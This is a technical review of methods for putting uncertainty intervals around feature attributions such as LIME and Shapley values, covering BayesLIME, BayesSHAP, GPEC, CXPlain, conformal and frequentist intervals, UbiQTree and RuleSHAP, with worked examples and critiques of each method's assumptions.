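| What the user acts on | What to attribute |
|---|---|
| A range that should contain the outcome | Interval width |
| A limit on one side, such as a reserve or a flood level | That endpoint |
| A cost that grows with the square of the error | Variance |
| The total of several outputs | Variance of the total |
| Classes with no order or distance between them | Entropy |
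| A whole sequence and how its parts vary together | Joint entropy and total correlation |

For a single normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ, the ideal interval width is proportional to σ, the variance is σ² and the entropy is ln σ plus a constant. All three rise with σ, but their attributions can still differ. For example, a feature that doubles σ always adds 0.69 nats to the entropy, whereas it adds more dollars to the width when the other features already make σ large.

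Attributing interval width is different from putting an interval around an attribution. The payment record's score of −$5,000 measures how much the record narrows the range for the unpaid amount. That score could change if the lender retrained its models, and an interval around it, such as −$6,000 to −$4,000, would show how precisely we know it. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) addresses this second kind of uncertainty by using conformal prediction to judge how close approximate Shapley values are to the exact ones. A narrow prediction interval doesn't guarantee a precise attribution, because models that make identical predictions on every real case can give the same feature very different scores.

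## Bayesian intervals for the attributions of one fixed model

An explainer that queries a model on a random sample of altered inputs can only estimate the attribution scores. Slack and colleagues put an interval around each estimate by using Bayesian versions of the regressions behind LIME and KernelSHAP. They call the resulting methods BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. For a fixed model and input, the interval shows how far the estimate might be from the score that unlimited queries would give.

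### From weighted regression to credible interval

Each perturbation is a list z of ones and zeros that records which features are present. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP assume that the model's output for z is

f(z) = φᵀz + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

Here φ holds the scores, π(z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the perturbation, and ε is whatever the linear formula misses. Dividing by π(z) allows larger misses for perturbations with low weight. The priors are

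φ | σ² ~ N(0, σ²I) and σ² ~ Inv-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

The first prior works like one extra observation per feature, with weight 1, in which only that feature is present and the output is zero. The second works like n₀ earlier observations with an average squared error of σ₀². Slack and colleagues set n₀ and σ₀² to 0.000001, so the second prior has almost no influence. The calculation then has five steps:

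1. Draw N perturbations, query the model on each, and collect the outputs in a list Y.
2. Compute V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹, where Z has one perturbation per row and Π is the diagonal matrix of weights.
3. Compute the posterior mean of the scores, φ̂ = VZᵀΠY.
4. Compute the weighted squared error, s² = [ (Y − Zφ̂)ᵀΠ(Y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂ ] / N.
5. Repeatedly draw σ² from its posterior, which lies close to s², and then φ from a normal distribution with mean φ̂ and covariance σ²V. The middle 95 per cent of a feature's draws is its 95 per cent credible interval.

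The posterior mean in step 3 equals the scores that LIME or KernelSHAP would give with the same perturbations and a small penalty on large scores. The Bayesian model therefore adds an interval around each score but does not improve the scores.

The prior's influence depends on the scale of the weights. With 20 features, KernelSHAP's formula gives a perturbation with ten features present a weight of about one millionth. If the software switches each feature on or off at random, 100 perturbations together weigh far less than the prior, and the scores shrink almost to zero. To avoid this, the software can draw subsets with probability proportional to their KernelSHAP weights and then weight them equally.

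When each feature is present in about half of the perturbations, the posterior variance of a score is roughly

4s² / (π̄N)

where π̄ is the average weight. With s² = 0.05, π̄ = 0.5 and N = 100, the standard deviation is 0.063. If a low income scores 0.11, its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.01 to 0.23, so 100 queries are too few to tell whether the low income raises the predicted risk.

### The separate error term

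Slack and colleagues also derive a posterior for the error ε, a Student-t distribution centred on zero with a scale close to s. They use the posterior density at zero, written P(ε = 0), to measure how well the linear explanation fits the model. For large N this density is about 0.4/s, which is 1.8 when s² = 0.05 and 4.0 when s² = 0.01. It gives almost no information beyond s, which is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the output.

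They tested this measure in a study with 31 students and researchers with a computer science background. For each of 15 images of handwritten digits, they generated explanations with between about 3 and 3,000 perturbations. They kept the LIME explanation with the best fit and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest P(ε = 0), then masked the features that each ranked highest. Participants misidentified 30.7 per cent of the digits masked with BayesLIME and 25.7 per cent of those masked with LIME, which suggests that BayesLIME had found more important parts of the image. The one-tailed p-value was 0.028. (The paper also gives standard errors of 0.003, which would imply a far smaller p-value.)

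Participants saw only masked digits, so the study tests how well the error term works for choosing an explanation. It doesn't show whether people understand credible intervals or make better decisions with them.

### How many more perturbations?

Setting the approximate variance equal to a target gives the number of additional perturbations, which Slack and colleagues call perturbations-to-go. After S initial perturbations, for 95 per cent confidence,

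G = 4s² / [ π̄ (W / 1.96)² ] − S

With s² = 0.05, π̄ = 0.5 and S = 100 as before, the first term for W = 0.1 is 0.4 / 0.0026, or about 154, so the user needs about 54 more perturbations. For W = 0.05, the first term is about 615, so the user needs about 515 more.

The paper describes W as the maximum width of the interval, but the formula sets W equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width. A user who enters 0.1 therefore gets an interval about 0.2 wide. To get a full width of 0.1, the user has to enter 0.05, which takes four times as many perturbations in total.

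Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 images of the digit 4, with 200 initial perturbations and six target widths. The widths they observed were close to the targets, which suggests that they also measured width from the centre. The number of perturbations needed per image ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones. A single default number would therefore waste queries on some images and be far too small for others.

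### What the coverage test measures

To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed 95 per cent intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the "true" scores. They used two tabular datasets, seven handwritten digits and four classes of photographs. Coverage ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 per cent for BayesLIME and from 87.9 to 98.4 per cent for BayesSHAP. BayesSHAP's lowest coverage was on COMPAS, where BayesLIME reached 95.5 per cent.

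The true scores came from the same method run with 10,000 perturbations, so the test shows that the intervals mostly account for the effect of using 100 perturbations instead of 10,000. It can't detect an error that both runs share, such as a linear formula that describes the model badly.

The results also depend on using a weak prior for σ². With n₀ = 100 and σ₀² = 0.00001, which amounts to 100 earlier observations of an almost perfect fit, BayesLIME's coverage on the digit 4 fell to 72.2 per cent. With the same n₀ and σ₀² = 1, it rose to 100 per cent, so the intervals were too wide. Slack and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to these choices holds only for priors much weaker than the data.

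### Misfit is not random noise

A trained model usually gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so the error ε is a fixed property of the model, although the regression treats it as random. In the loan example, the model predicts 0.1 with neither feature, 0.2 with only the low income, 0.3 with only the missed payment and 0.6 with both. A linear fit with an intercept and equal weights on the four predictions attributes 0.2 to the low income and 0.3 to the missed payment, and it misses each prediction by 0.05.

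Four queries reveal everything about this model, so more queries can't change the scores. But the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.05 after four queries. If the software repeats each query 25 times, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, although the repeats add no information.

With 20 features there are about a million possible perturbations, so a small sample rarely repeats one. Because the software picks the perturbations at random, the misfit varies from draw to draw, and the interval approximates how much the scores would change between runs. In a demonstration on simple functions of two features, Slack and colleagues ran LIME 1,000 times and found that the region from a single BayesLIME run captured the spread of those 1,000 results.

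The approximation still assumes that misses are larger for perturbations with lower weight. If the misses are instead equally large everywhere, and half of the perturbations have weight 1 and half have weight 0.1, the scores vary 29 per cent more between runs than the posterior implies. A nominal 95 per cent interval then has only about 87 per cent coverage. Rerunning the explainer with different seeds measures the variation without this assumption.

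Rounded outputs cause another problem. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among options described in text, including one whose interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. None of the methods tested gave calibrated intervals for a word's effect under this rounding. If removing a word changes the probability by less than the rounding step, the output may not change at all, and repeating the query won't help. When nearly every output rounds to the same number, the estimated error and the interval's width both shrink almost to zero.

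### What remains after unlimited queries

Slack and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that as the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty about the scores falls to zero, while the error term converges to the misfit of the linear explanation. A very narrow interval therefore means only that the software has made enough queries, and the explanation may still fit badly.

Suppose a model predicts 0.9 when exactly one of two features is present and 0.1 otherwise. With equal weights, both features score zero, and enough queries make the intervals around zero as narrow as we like. Yet removing either feature from a case that has both raises the prediction by 0.8. The user's only sign of this problem is the error term, which stays at 0.4.

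For BayesSHAP, by contrast, a large error term shows that the features interact, so separate scores leave out much of what the model does. Both Shapley values in this example are also zero, and they are correct for this value function however badly the linear formula fits.

The scores also depend on the kernel, which sets the weight of each perturbation. In the loan example, equal weights give the low income a LIME score of 0.2. If we narrow the kernel until the perturbation with both features off has almost no influence, the fit depends on the other three perturbations, and the score becomes 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. With enough queries, the software could report 0.200 ± 0.001 for one kernel and 0.300 ± 0.001 for the other. Both intervals are correct because each covers the coefficient for its own kernel.

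The intervals also don't account for how the attributions might change if the model were retrained, however many queries the software makes. Slack and colleagues warn that attacks exploiting how LIME and SHAP sample perturbations would probably work against the Bayesian versions too. More queries to a manipulated model would then narrow the interval around misleading scores.

### Focused sampling

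When each query is slow or costly, choosing the perturbations carefully can save time. Slack and colleagues propose focused sampling, which starts from a small random sample. It then generates a batch of candidates and computes how uncertain the linear explanation is about the model's output for each:

variance = (zᵀVz + 1) s² × N/(N − 2)

The software queries the model mostly on the candidates with the highest variance, refits the explanation and repeats. The model's outputs enter this formula only through s², which is the same for every candidate. The method therefore favours combinations of features that the sample has covered poorly, regardless of how hard the model is to fit there.

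A linear fit to a nonlinear model depends on which perturbations it uses, so focused sampling could converge to different scores than random sampling. Slack and colleagues checked this on photographs by measuring the total absolute difference from scores computed with 10,000 random perturbations. Focused sampling reached a difference of 0.1 after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. After about 1,000 queries, the difference was about 0.06. They conclude that focused sampling causes no bias in practice, but this is one experiment, and the remaining difference could include a small bias.

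They also report that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53 per cent more stable than LIME and SHAP. They made small changes to 40 test cases from each of four datasets and compared the local Lipschitz ratios, using the same number of perturbations for the Bayesian and ordinary methods. Stability improved in every comparison except BayesSHAP on German credit data. The gain most likely comes from the focused sampling that the Bayesian versions used in this test, since their posterior mean matches the ordinary scores when the perturbations are the same.

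A later comparison found little gain in repeatability. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) object in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* that focused sampling ignores how close a candidate perturbation is to the case being explained. Their method, EAGLE, chooses candidates with a high value of π(z) zᵀVz, a rule they derive by maximising the expected information about the scores. They explained 50 cases per dataset several times, using 500 perturbations each time, and compared the top five features from each pair of runs. The table gives the number of features the two runs shared, divided by the number that appeared in either.

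| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| German credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Gamma telescope | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| Photographs | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 |

Chugh and colleagues repeated the explanation of an unchanged case and found BayesLIME slightly more repeatable than LIME on images and about the same on tabular data. This is compatible with the 53 per cent gain, which Slack and colleagues measured by changing the input.

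Focused sampling also takes more computing time. For 500 perturbations of a COMPAS case, LIME took 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2 and BayesLIME 14.6. At its speed, LIME could draw about 65,000 random perturbations in 14.6 seconds. For a model as fast as the random forest in this test, drawing more perturbations at random is better than focused sampling.

### GPEC and complicated decision boundaries

Two similar applicants can get very different explanations if the boundary between approval and rejection bends sharply near them. GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty), which Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, adds this source of uncertainty to the explainer's own noise. It works with any attribution method:

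1. Find points on the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is 0.5.
2. Measure the distances between these points along the boundary. A winding boundary gives longer distances than a flat one.
3. Define the similarity of two cases as the average of exp(−λ × distance) over pairs of boundary points, giving more weight to points near the two cases. The constant λ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
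4. Explain a set of training cases and estimate the noise in each score, for example from BayesSHAP or by rerunning the explainer.
5. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a new case's score from the scores of similar cases, and report the variance of its prediction.

If we scale the similarity so that it equals 1 for identical cases, and only one explained case is available, the variance is

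1 − k² / (1 + σ²)

where k is its similarity to the new case and σ² is the noise in its score. With no noise, the variance is 0.19 for k = 0.9 and 0.91 for k = 0.3. With k = 0.9 and σ² = 0.5, it is 0.46. A complicated boundary lowers k, and a noisy explainer raises σ².

The variance formula does not include the scores, even with many explained cases. If the explainer has no noise, every feature of a case therefore gets the same uncertainty, whether its score is large or zero. A noiseless explainer also returns the new case's score exactly, so the variance is better read as a warning that the explanation could change for slightly different inputs. The size of the variance is not tied to the scale of the scores, and Hill and colleagues do not test how often a GPEC interval contains a true score.

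The experiments test whether GPEC responds to complicated boundaries. On artificial data with a boundary that oscillates rapidly in the middle, GPEC's uncertainty was highest there, while BayesLIME and BayesSHAP with 200 perturbations gave nearly uniform values. As progressively stronger regularisation simplified the models, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on German credit data, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 on a set of small photographs. BayesLIME's uncertainty also fell by 70 per cent on handwritten digits, probably because a linear formula fits a smoother model better.

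In a case study, Hill and colleagues explained a diabetes model trained on 27 features. For five patients with unusually low sodium, BayesLIME gave sodium almost no importance, but GPEC rated the uncertainty as medium. Hill and colleagues suggest investigating these cases further, though they had no true scores to check GPEC's rating against.

Once trained, GPEC took 0.11 seconds to produce uncertainties for 100 people in census data, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. But training took about 36 minutes, nearly all of it spent finding the boundary, so GPEC saves time only after about 1,500 cases. It works only for classification and can't detect sharp changes in the predicted probability that never cross the boundary.

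### CXPlain and bootstrap intervals

*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains a neural network to explain another model's predictions. The method masks one feature at a time in each training case and measures how much the original model's loss rises. Dividing each rise by the total across all features gives importances that add up to 1, which the network learns to predict from the inputs. Computing these importances requires true labels, but the trained network can explain new cases without them.

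To get intervals, CXPlain trains M explanation networks, each on training cases drawn at random with replacement. A feature's importance is the median of the M predictions, and its 90 per cent interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. The model being explained stays the same throughout. The intervals capture how much the explanation network depends on its training cases. They do not cover Shapley values, because CXPlain removes only one feature at a time.

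Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on a model that distinguishes the digits 3 and 8. For 100 test images, they ranked pixels by how much masking them changed the model's log-odds and compared this ranking with CXPlain's. Among the most important pixels, wider intervals correlated with larger errors in rank. The correlation was clearly stronger than for random intervals even with five networks, and stronger still with 100.

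This supports using the width to find doubtful scores, but it doesn't show that 90 per cent of the intervals contain the right value. Making every interval ten times narrower would leave the correlation unchanged but greatly reduce the coverage. The networks can also share an error, for example because they are all too simple, and their importance scores are then close together but wrong.

### Which range covers what

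| Method | Quantity | Source of variation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME | Coefficient of the best linear fit under the chosen kernel | Random draw of perturbations | The misfit behaves like normal noise |
| BayesSHAP | Shapley value of the fixed model | Random draw of perturbations | The misfit behaves like normal noise |
| GPEC | Score predicted from similar cases | Complicated boundary and explainer noise | Similarity along the boundary predicts similar explanations |
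| CXPlain | Importance predicted by the explanation network | Training cases of that network | The networks' spread reflects their error |

None of these ranges includes the effect of retraining the original model. In the earlier example, two models have logits 2x₁ and 2x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Each model has a flat boundary and a perfect linear fit, and masking its unused feature doesn't change its output. All four methods can therefore give narrow ranges for both models, even though they attribute the two models' outputs to different features.

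## Intervals for the attributions of the best model, which is unknown

An economist who studies loan defaults wants to know how features such as income and payment record relate to default in the population. Even a very precise explanation of one lender's trained model may not answer that. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, call this aim scientific inquiry, in contrast to auditing a trained model. They build intervals for the attribution of the best model, the one with the lowest expected loss in its class. Nobody knows which model that is, because the expected loss is an average over the whole population and we only have a sample.

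Write f* for the best model and φ(f) for the attribution that a model f gives a feature. The interval C should satisfy

P( φ(f*) ∈ C ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated error rate. Suppose the class contains the true distribution of the outcome given the features, and only the true probabilities minimise the loss, as with log loss. Then f* is that true distribution, and its attributions describe the data. A rejected applicant still needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, even if it is far from the best one.

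### The range over near-optimal models

The frequentist procedure of Marx and colleagues assumes uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − α, the training loss L_n(f) and the expected loss L(f) differ by at most ε_n for every model in the class at once. For any model f, it follows that

L_n(f*) ≤ L(f*) + ε_n ≤ L(f) + ε_n ≤ L_n(f) + 2ε_n

The middle step holds because f* has the lowest expected loss. The training loss of the best model is therefore within 2ε_n of the lowest training loss, which gives a way to search for its attribution:

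1. Train the model with the lowest training loss and record that loss.
2. For a series of weights λ between 0 and 1, train a model to minimise λφ(f) + (1 − λ)L_n(f), which trades a good fit for a low attribution. Repeat with −φ(f) to find high attributions.
3. Discard every model whose training loss exceeds the minimum by more than 2ε_n.
4. Report the lowest and highest attributions among the remaining models.

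Correlation between features can make this range very wide. Take a linear model with squared loss, features with a variance of 1, and an allowance 2ε_n of 0.09. If a feature is independent of the others, its coefficient can move by 0.3 in either direction before the loss rises by 0.09. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, one coefficient can rise by 2.1 with the same increase in loss, as long as the other falls by nearly as much. For a case one unit above the mean, the score equals the coefficient, so the interval is 0.6 wide for the independent feature and 4.3 wide for each of the correlated ones.

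More data won't always narrow the range. In the earlier example where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models with logits 2x₁ and 2x₂ have the same expected loss. Both stay in the set at any sample size, so the interval for the marginal score of x₁ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 includes 0 and 2.

### Quantiles over posterior samples

The Bayesian procedure needs a posterior distribution over models, given the data D:

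1. Draw T models independently from the posterior.
2. Compute the feature's attribution in each model and sort the T scores.
3. Report the range from the score at rank (α/2)(T + 1), rounded down, to the score at rank (1 − α/2)(T + 1), rounded up.

With T = 100 and α = 0.05, the interval runs from the 2nd to the 99th score. These scores only estimate the posterior quantiles, but the guarantee holds for finite T. If we draw one more model, its score comes from the same distribution as the other 100, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions among them. Since 97 of those positions lie between the 2nd and the 99th score, the interval contains the new score with probability 97/101, or 96.0 per cent. Under the posterior, the unknown true model is another such draw, so the same probability applies to its score.

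A 95 per cent interval needs at least 39 samples, because with fewer, even the range from the lowest score to the highest has less than 95 per cent coverage. Coverage is an average over possible draws of the samples. With 100 samples, the posterior probability inside a particular interval varies around 96 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

### Calibration on simulated data

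Exact posterior samples are rarely available for neural networks. The conformal procedure needs only a prior and a training algorithm. Ordinary conformal prediction learns from past errors, but nobody has observed the true attribution for a real dataset, so Marx and colleagues simulate datasets for which they know it:

1. Train a model f̂ on the real data and compute φ(f̂).
2. Draw a model f_t from the prior, keep the real inputs, and generate new outcomes from f_t.
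3. Train a model f̂_t on these simulated data with the same algorithm.
4. Record the error |φ(f_t) − φ(f̂_t)|.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 T times and let τ be the error at rank (1 − α)(T + 1), rounded up.
6. Report φ(f̂) ± τ.

With 100 simulations, τ is the 96th smallest error. If the real outcomes also came from a model drawn from the prior, then by the same rank argument the real error is at most τ with probability at least 96/101.

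The interval's width, 2τ, depends on the inputs and the simulations but not on the real outcomes. So the interval is as wide for surprising data as for typical data, and the coverage holds only on average over the datasets that the prior could produce.

| Procedure | Guarantee | What is random | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | P( φ(f*) ∈ C ) ≥ 1 − α | The data | A valid ε_n and the true extremes |
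| Bayesian | P( φ(f) ∈ C \| D ) ≥ 1 − α | The true model, given the data, and the T posterior draws | The right prior and exact posterior samples |
| Conformal | P( φ(f) ∈ C ) ≥ 1 − α | The true model, the data and the simulations | The right prior |

In the frequentist case, the best model is fixed, and the guarantee holds no matter which model in the class is best. The Bayesian guarantee implies the conformal one, because coverage that holds for each dataset also holds on average over datasets.

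### The synthetic test

To check the coverage against a target of 95 per cent, Marx and colleagues used three normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.99 between the first two. They generated 100 true linear models, drawing each coefficient from a standard normal distribution, and then generated 100 cases from each model with a noise variance of 1. They compared their intervals with a naive method that refits the model repeatedly and reports the spread of the attributions.

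| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

With three features and 100 models, each coverage figure is computed from 300 intervals. Its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points even if the intervals are independent, so the test can't distinguish between the Bayesian and conformal methods.

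The frequentist intervals are about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones because the bound on ε_n is very conservative. One of its terms is 3√( ln(1/α) / (2n) ), which equals 0.37 for 100 cases, so the procedure accepts models whose loss is within some margin of the minimum, and that margin is at least 0.73. In ordinary linear regression with this noise, the true model's training loss exceeds the minimum by no more than 0.078 in 95 per cent of datasets. The width grows with the square root of the margin, so this term alone makes the intervals about three times as wide as necessary. For a small linear model, the classical confidence region is a better choice.

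Marx and colleagues also tested a wrong prior by drawing the true coefficients from a distribution with a different mean or variance.

| True coefficients | Bayesian: coverage | Bayesian: width | Conformal: coverage | Conformal: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the prior assumes | 95.0% | 0.97 | 96.0% | 1.05 |
| Mean 1 instead of 0 | 75.1% | 0.86 | 98.7% | 1.06 |
| Variance 0.5 instead of 1 | 96.0% | 0.87 | 98.0% | 1.06 |

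The fall in coverage to 75.1 per cent shows the danger of trusting a prior, but the fall is larger than this set-up can easily explain. The data determine the third coefficient and the sum of the first two quite precisely, so the prior matters mainly for the difference between the first two. Raising every prior mean by 1 leaves the prior right about that difference, so an exact posterior should lose almost no coverage.

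The conformal method isn't generally safer either. Suppose the true coefficients of the correlated pair are 4 and 0, which is very unlikely under the prior. The Bayesian 95 per cent interval for each coefficient contains the true value in slightly less than half of all datasets. Conformal intervals from models fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, have the same centre and almost the same width when the penalty is 1, and they miss the true value about as often.

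The paper's formula for the Shapley values of a linear model is worth checking before reuse, because it multiplies the usual score, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, by f(x) / (f(x) − E[f(X)]). This factor is 1 in the test, where the features have a mean of zero, but not for features with a nonzero mean, such as income.

### Why refitted models miss the target

Refitting fails partly because the new fits reuse the same data. With 100 cases and a correlation of 0.99 between two features, the least-squares coefficient of either feature has a standard error of about 0.7. If chance makes the first feature look weak in this dataset, it will look weak in most subsamples too. The attributions then vary around the estimate from the full dataset instead of the true value.

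Overlap between the subsamples also makes the spread too small. The standard deviation between refits on random 80 per cent subsamples is only about half that between refits on fresh datasets, so a nominal 95 per cent interval has actual coverage of about 67 per cent. Subsamples of half the data give roughly the right spread for an unbiased estimate.

A penalty adds an error that refitting doesn't reveal, because the penalty pulls every refit towards equal coefficients. If the true coefficients of the pair are 1 and 0, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 and 100 cases gives about 0.75 and 0.25 on average. In an illustration with these true coefficients, Marx and colleagues refitted a linear model on 100 subsamples, and the refits consistently underestimated the importance of the first feature.

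### When the guarantees fail

All three procedures depend on the model class. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 or −1 with even odds, and the expected outcome is their product. The best linear model gives both features zero weight, so with enough data the frequentist interval shrinks towards zero. But when both features equal 1, each has a true score of 0.5. The interval is correct for the best linear model but isn't useful for understanding the data. Simulating from linear models wouldn't reveal the problem, because the simulated outcomes would be linear too.

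The frequentist search can report an interval that is too narrow. Minimising the mixed objective for a neural network is a non-convex problem, so training can stop before it reaches the lowest or highest attribution, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Even perfect training may miss some extremes, because minimising a weighted sum can miss parts of a non-convex trade-off between fit and attribution. If the search overestimates the minimum loss, it admits too many models, which widens the interval.

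A useful ε_n is hard to obtain for flexible networks. Such a network can memorise the training outcomes and be wrong everywhere else, which gives it a near-zero training loss but a large expected loss. Since ε_n has to cover that gap, a valid bound may admit nearly every model. A smaller ε_n gives a more informative interval, but one that is no longer guaranteed to contain the best model's attribution.

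The prior is the weak point of the Bayesian and conformal procedures. Marx and colleagues tried a normal prior with the same variance for every weight when they computed conformal intervals for the pixel attributions of networks that recognise handwritten digits. A network with random weights doesn't recognise digits, so the simulated labels have little to do with what the images show. The threshold τ then measures how well training recovers the attributions of random networks. If those networks barely respond to their inputs, their attributions are small and so are the errors in recovering them, and τ may be far too small for a network that does recognise digits.

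Marx and colleagues also tried a prior centred on the weights of a network partly trained on other images. This prior gives more realistic labels, but it assumes that the best model has similar weights, even though networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The intervals narrowed quickly with more training images, and their width was negligible at 10,000. They suggest that the networks may converge to similar explanations, and they stress that the coverage depends on the prior.

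A further experiment computed conformal intervals for each feature's average absolute Shapley value on eight tabular datasets. In the dataset on cars' fuel economy, engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance and narrow intervals. In a protein dataset, the intervals were too wide to support a ranking. Because the true importances are unknown, these results show how much a scientist could conclude from the intervals, but not whether the intervals have the stated coverage.

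Intervals with 95 per cent coverage for each feature also don't guarantee 95 per cent coverage for the whole explanation. In an image with 784 pixels, they miss about 39 pixels on average. Dividing α by 784 would fix this, but the conformal method would then need at least 15,679 simulations. Recording the largest error over all pixels in each simulation gives joint coverage with only 100 simulations, but the interval then has the same width for every pixel unless the user first scales the errors.

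### Brain scans and the judgement of annotators

In *Can You Trust Your Model?*, Ren, Low and colleagues (2026) applied the frequentist procedure to a U-Net, a neural network that marks the regions of a brain tumour on MRI scans. Each patient has four types of scan, called contrasts, and the Shapley values measure how much each contrast contributes to the network's performance. The researchers first measured the spread of these values across cross-validation models, then searched for near-optimal models with low and high attributions, as in the mixed objective above.

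They report that the cross-validation ranges could give inconclusive or misleading answers about whether the network agrees with clinical practice. The frequentist intervals correlated moderately with the annotators' consensus ranking of the contrasts. This correlation is relevant to doctors, but it doesn't test coverage, because the best model may use the contrasts differently from a person. A valid guarantee would also require an ε_n that holds for a network as flexible as a U-Net, and a search that finds the true extremes.

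An earlier study, *Clinical Interpretability of Deep Learning Segmentation Through Shapley-Derived Agreement and Uncertainty Metrics* (2025), shows a use for the variation between cross-validation models. It used scans of 1,351 patients and four network architectures. It measured the worth of a set of contrasts by the Dice score, which is the overlap between the predicted and actual tumour regions. Two medical students ranked the contrasts for 101 patients, and a published protocol supplied a general ranking. The U-Net's ranking agreed more closely with both the students' rankings and the protocol's on patients for whom its Dice score was high.

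The study then measured how much each patient's ranking of the contrasts varied across five cross-validation models. Patients whose rankings varied more tended to have lower Dice scores (correlation −0.58 for the U-Net). This is probably partly because the Shapley values add up to the Dice score with all contrasts minus the score with none. When the network finds almost none of the tumour, all four values therefore tend to be close to zero and easily change order. Among patients with low variation, the correlation was weakly positive, so a stable ranking did not indicate a better segmentation.

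Variation across folds can be a warning of poor performance, but it has the same weakness as other naive intervals. In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three quarters of their training data.

### UbiQTree and the trees of one forest

A random forest already contains many trees with different attributions, so comparing its trees can substitute for retraining and takes less computation. *UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to estimate the uncertainty of SHAP values. It weights each tree in one trained forest by its accuracy on the cases left out of that tree's training sample. It then repeatedly draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution centred on these values, selects trees according to the drawn weights, and records how the SHAP values change.

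The user's choice of the Dirichlet concentration α largely determines the result. (This α has nothing to do with the error rate.) If s is the weighted standard deviation of a feature's score between single trees, the standard deviation of the randomly weighted average is

s / √(α + 1)

For α = 0.5, a value that Dubey and colleagues use, this is 82 per cent of s, because each draw puts most of its weight on a few trees. For α = 99, with the same forest and data, it is 10 per cent. Selecting a finite number of trees adds more variation. Changing α doesn't change the average weight of any tree, although they say that a low α favours the more accurate trees.

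They also split the variance of the SHAP values into aleatoric, epistemic and "entanglement" parts. The standard law of total variance gives

Var(φ) = E_D[ Var(φ | D) ] + Var_D( E[φ | D] )

where D is the training data. The first term is the variation from random training on fixed data, and the second is the variation from the data. Nothing remains for an entanglement term. Dubey and colleagues nevertheless subtract a covariance, and their algorithm computes a different one, between the mean and the variance of the scores. That covariance has the units of a score cubed, so it can't form part of a variance. Their "aleatoric" part also includes randomness in how the forest grows its trees, which says little about noise in the outcome.

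The algorithm also adds half of the variance between trees to each attribution. This always raises the attribution, so the attributions generally no longer add up to the prediction.

In a model of how long patients stay in hospital, Dubey and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 between a feature's importance and its uncertainty. They conclude that the model's explanations are least reliable for the features that matter most. But a feature's scores can't vary much if they are near zero in every tree, so some correlation is almost inevitable. Dividing the standard deviation by the size of the score would give a fairer comparison. Their three case studies use medical datasets without known true attributions, so the results can't show how often the intervals contain the best model's attributions.

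### BART and RuleSHAP

Bayesian tree models can give credible intervals for Shapley values that include uncertainty about which model is right, unlike BayesSHAP's intervals, which are for one fixed model. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees under a prior that limits each tree's influence. BART software draws many versions of the whole model from an approximate posterior and computes Shapley values for each to form the intervals.

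Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, cite earlier findings that BART has suboptimal coverage and produces false positives, especially in small samples. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of choosing a prior for such a complicated model. Their alternative, RuleSHAP, combines linear terms with simple rules such as "age over 50 and high glucose":

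1. Fit a Bayesian linear model and keep its residuals, so that the rules only have to describe what the linear terms miss.
2. Fit a random forest to the residuals and use its predictions to simulate new outcomes for each tree of a second forest.
3. Turn the branches of the second forest into rules.
4. Fit a Bayesian regression to the linear terms and rules, with a prior that pulls unimportant coefficients towards zero.
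5. Compute marginal Shapley values for each posterior draw and take the middle 95 per cent.

The simulated outcomes in step 2 reduce double counting. If the forest chose its rules to fit the same outcomes that the regression later used, the rules would look better supported than they are. The prior in step 4 shrinks linear terms and rules separately, because many useless rules could otherwise pull the linear effects towards zero.

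Spadaccini and colleagues compared RuleSHAP with BART and an older rule-based method, HorseRule, on simulated data with five relevant and five irrelevant features. They generated 100 datasets at each of three sample sizes, from 500 to 3,000 cases, and counted how often the 95 per cent intervals excluded zero. BART was the worst at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant features. RuleSHAP's intervals excluded zero least often for irrelevant features and most often for relevant ones.

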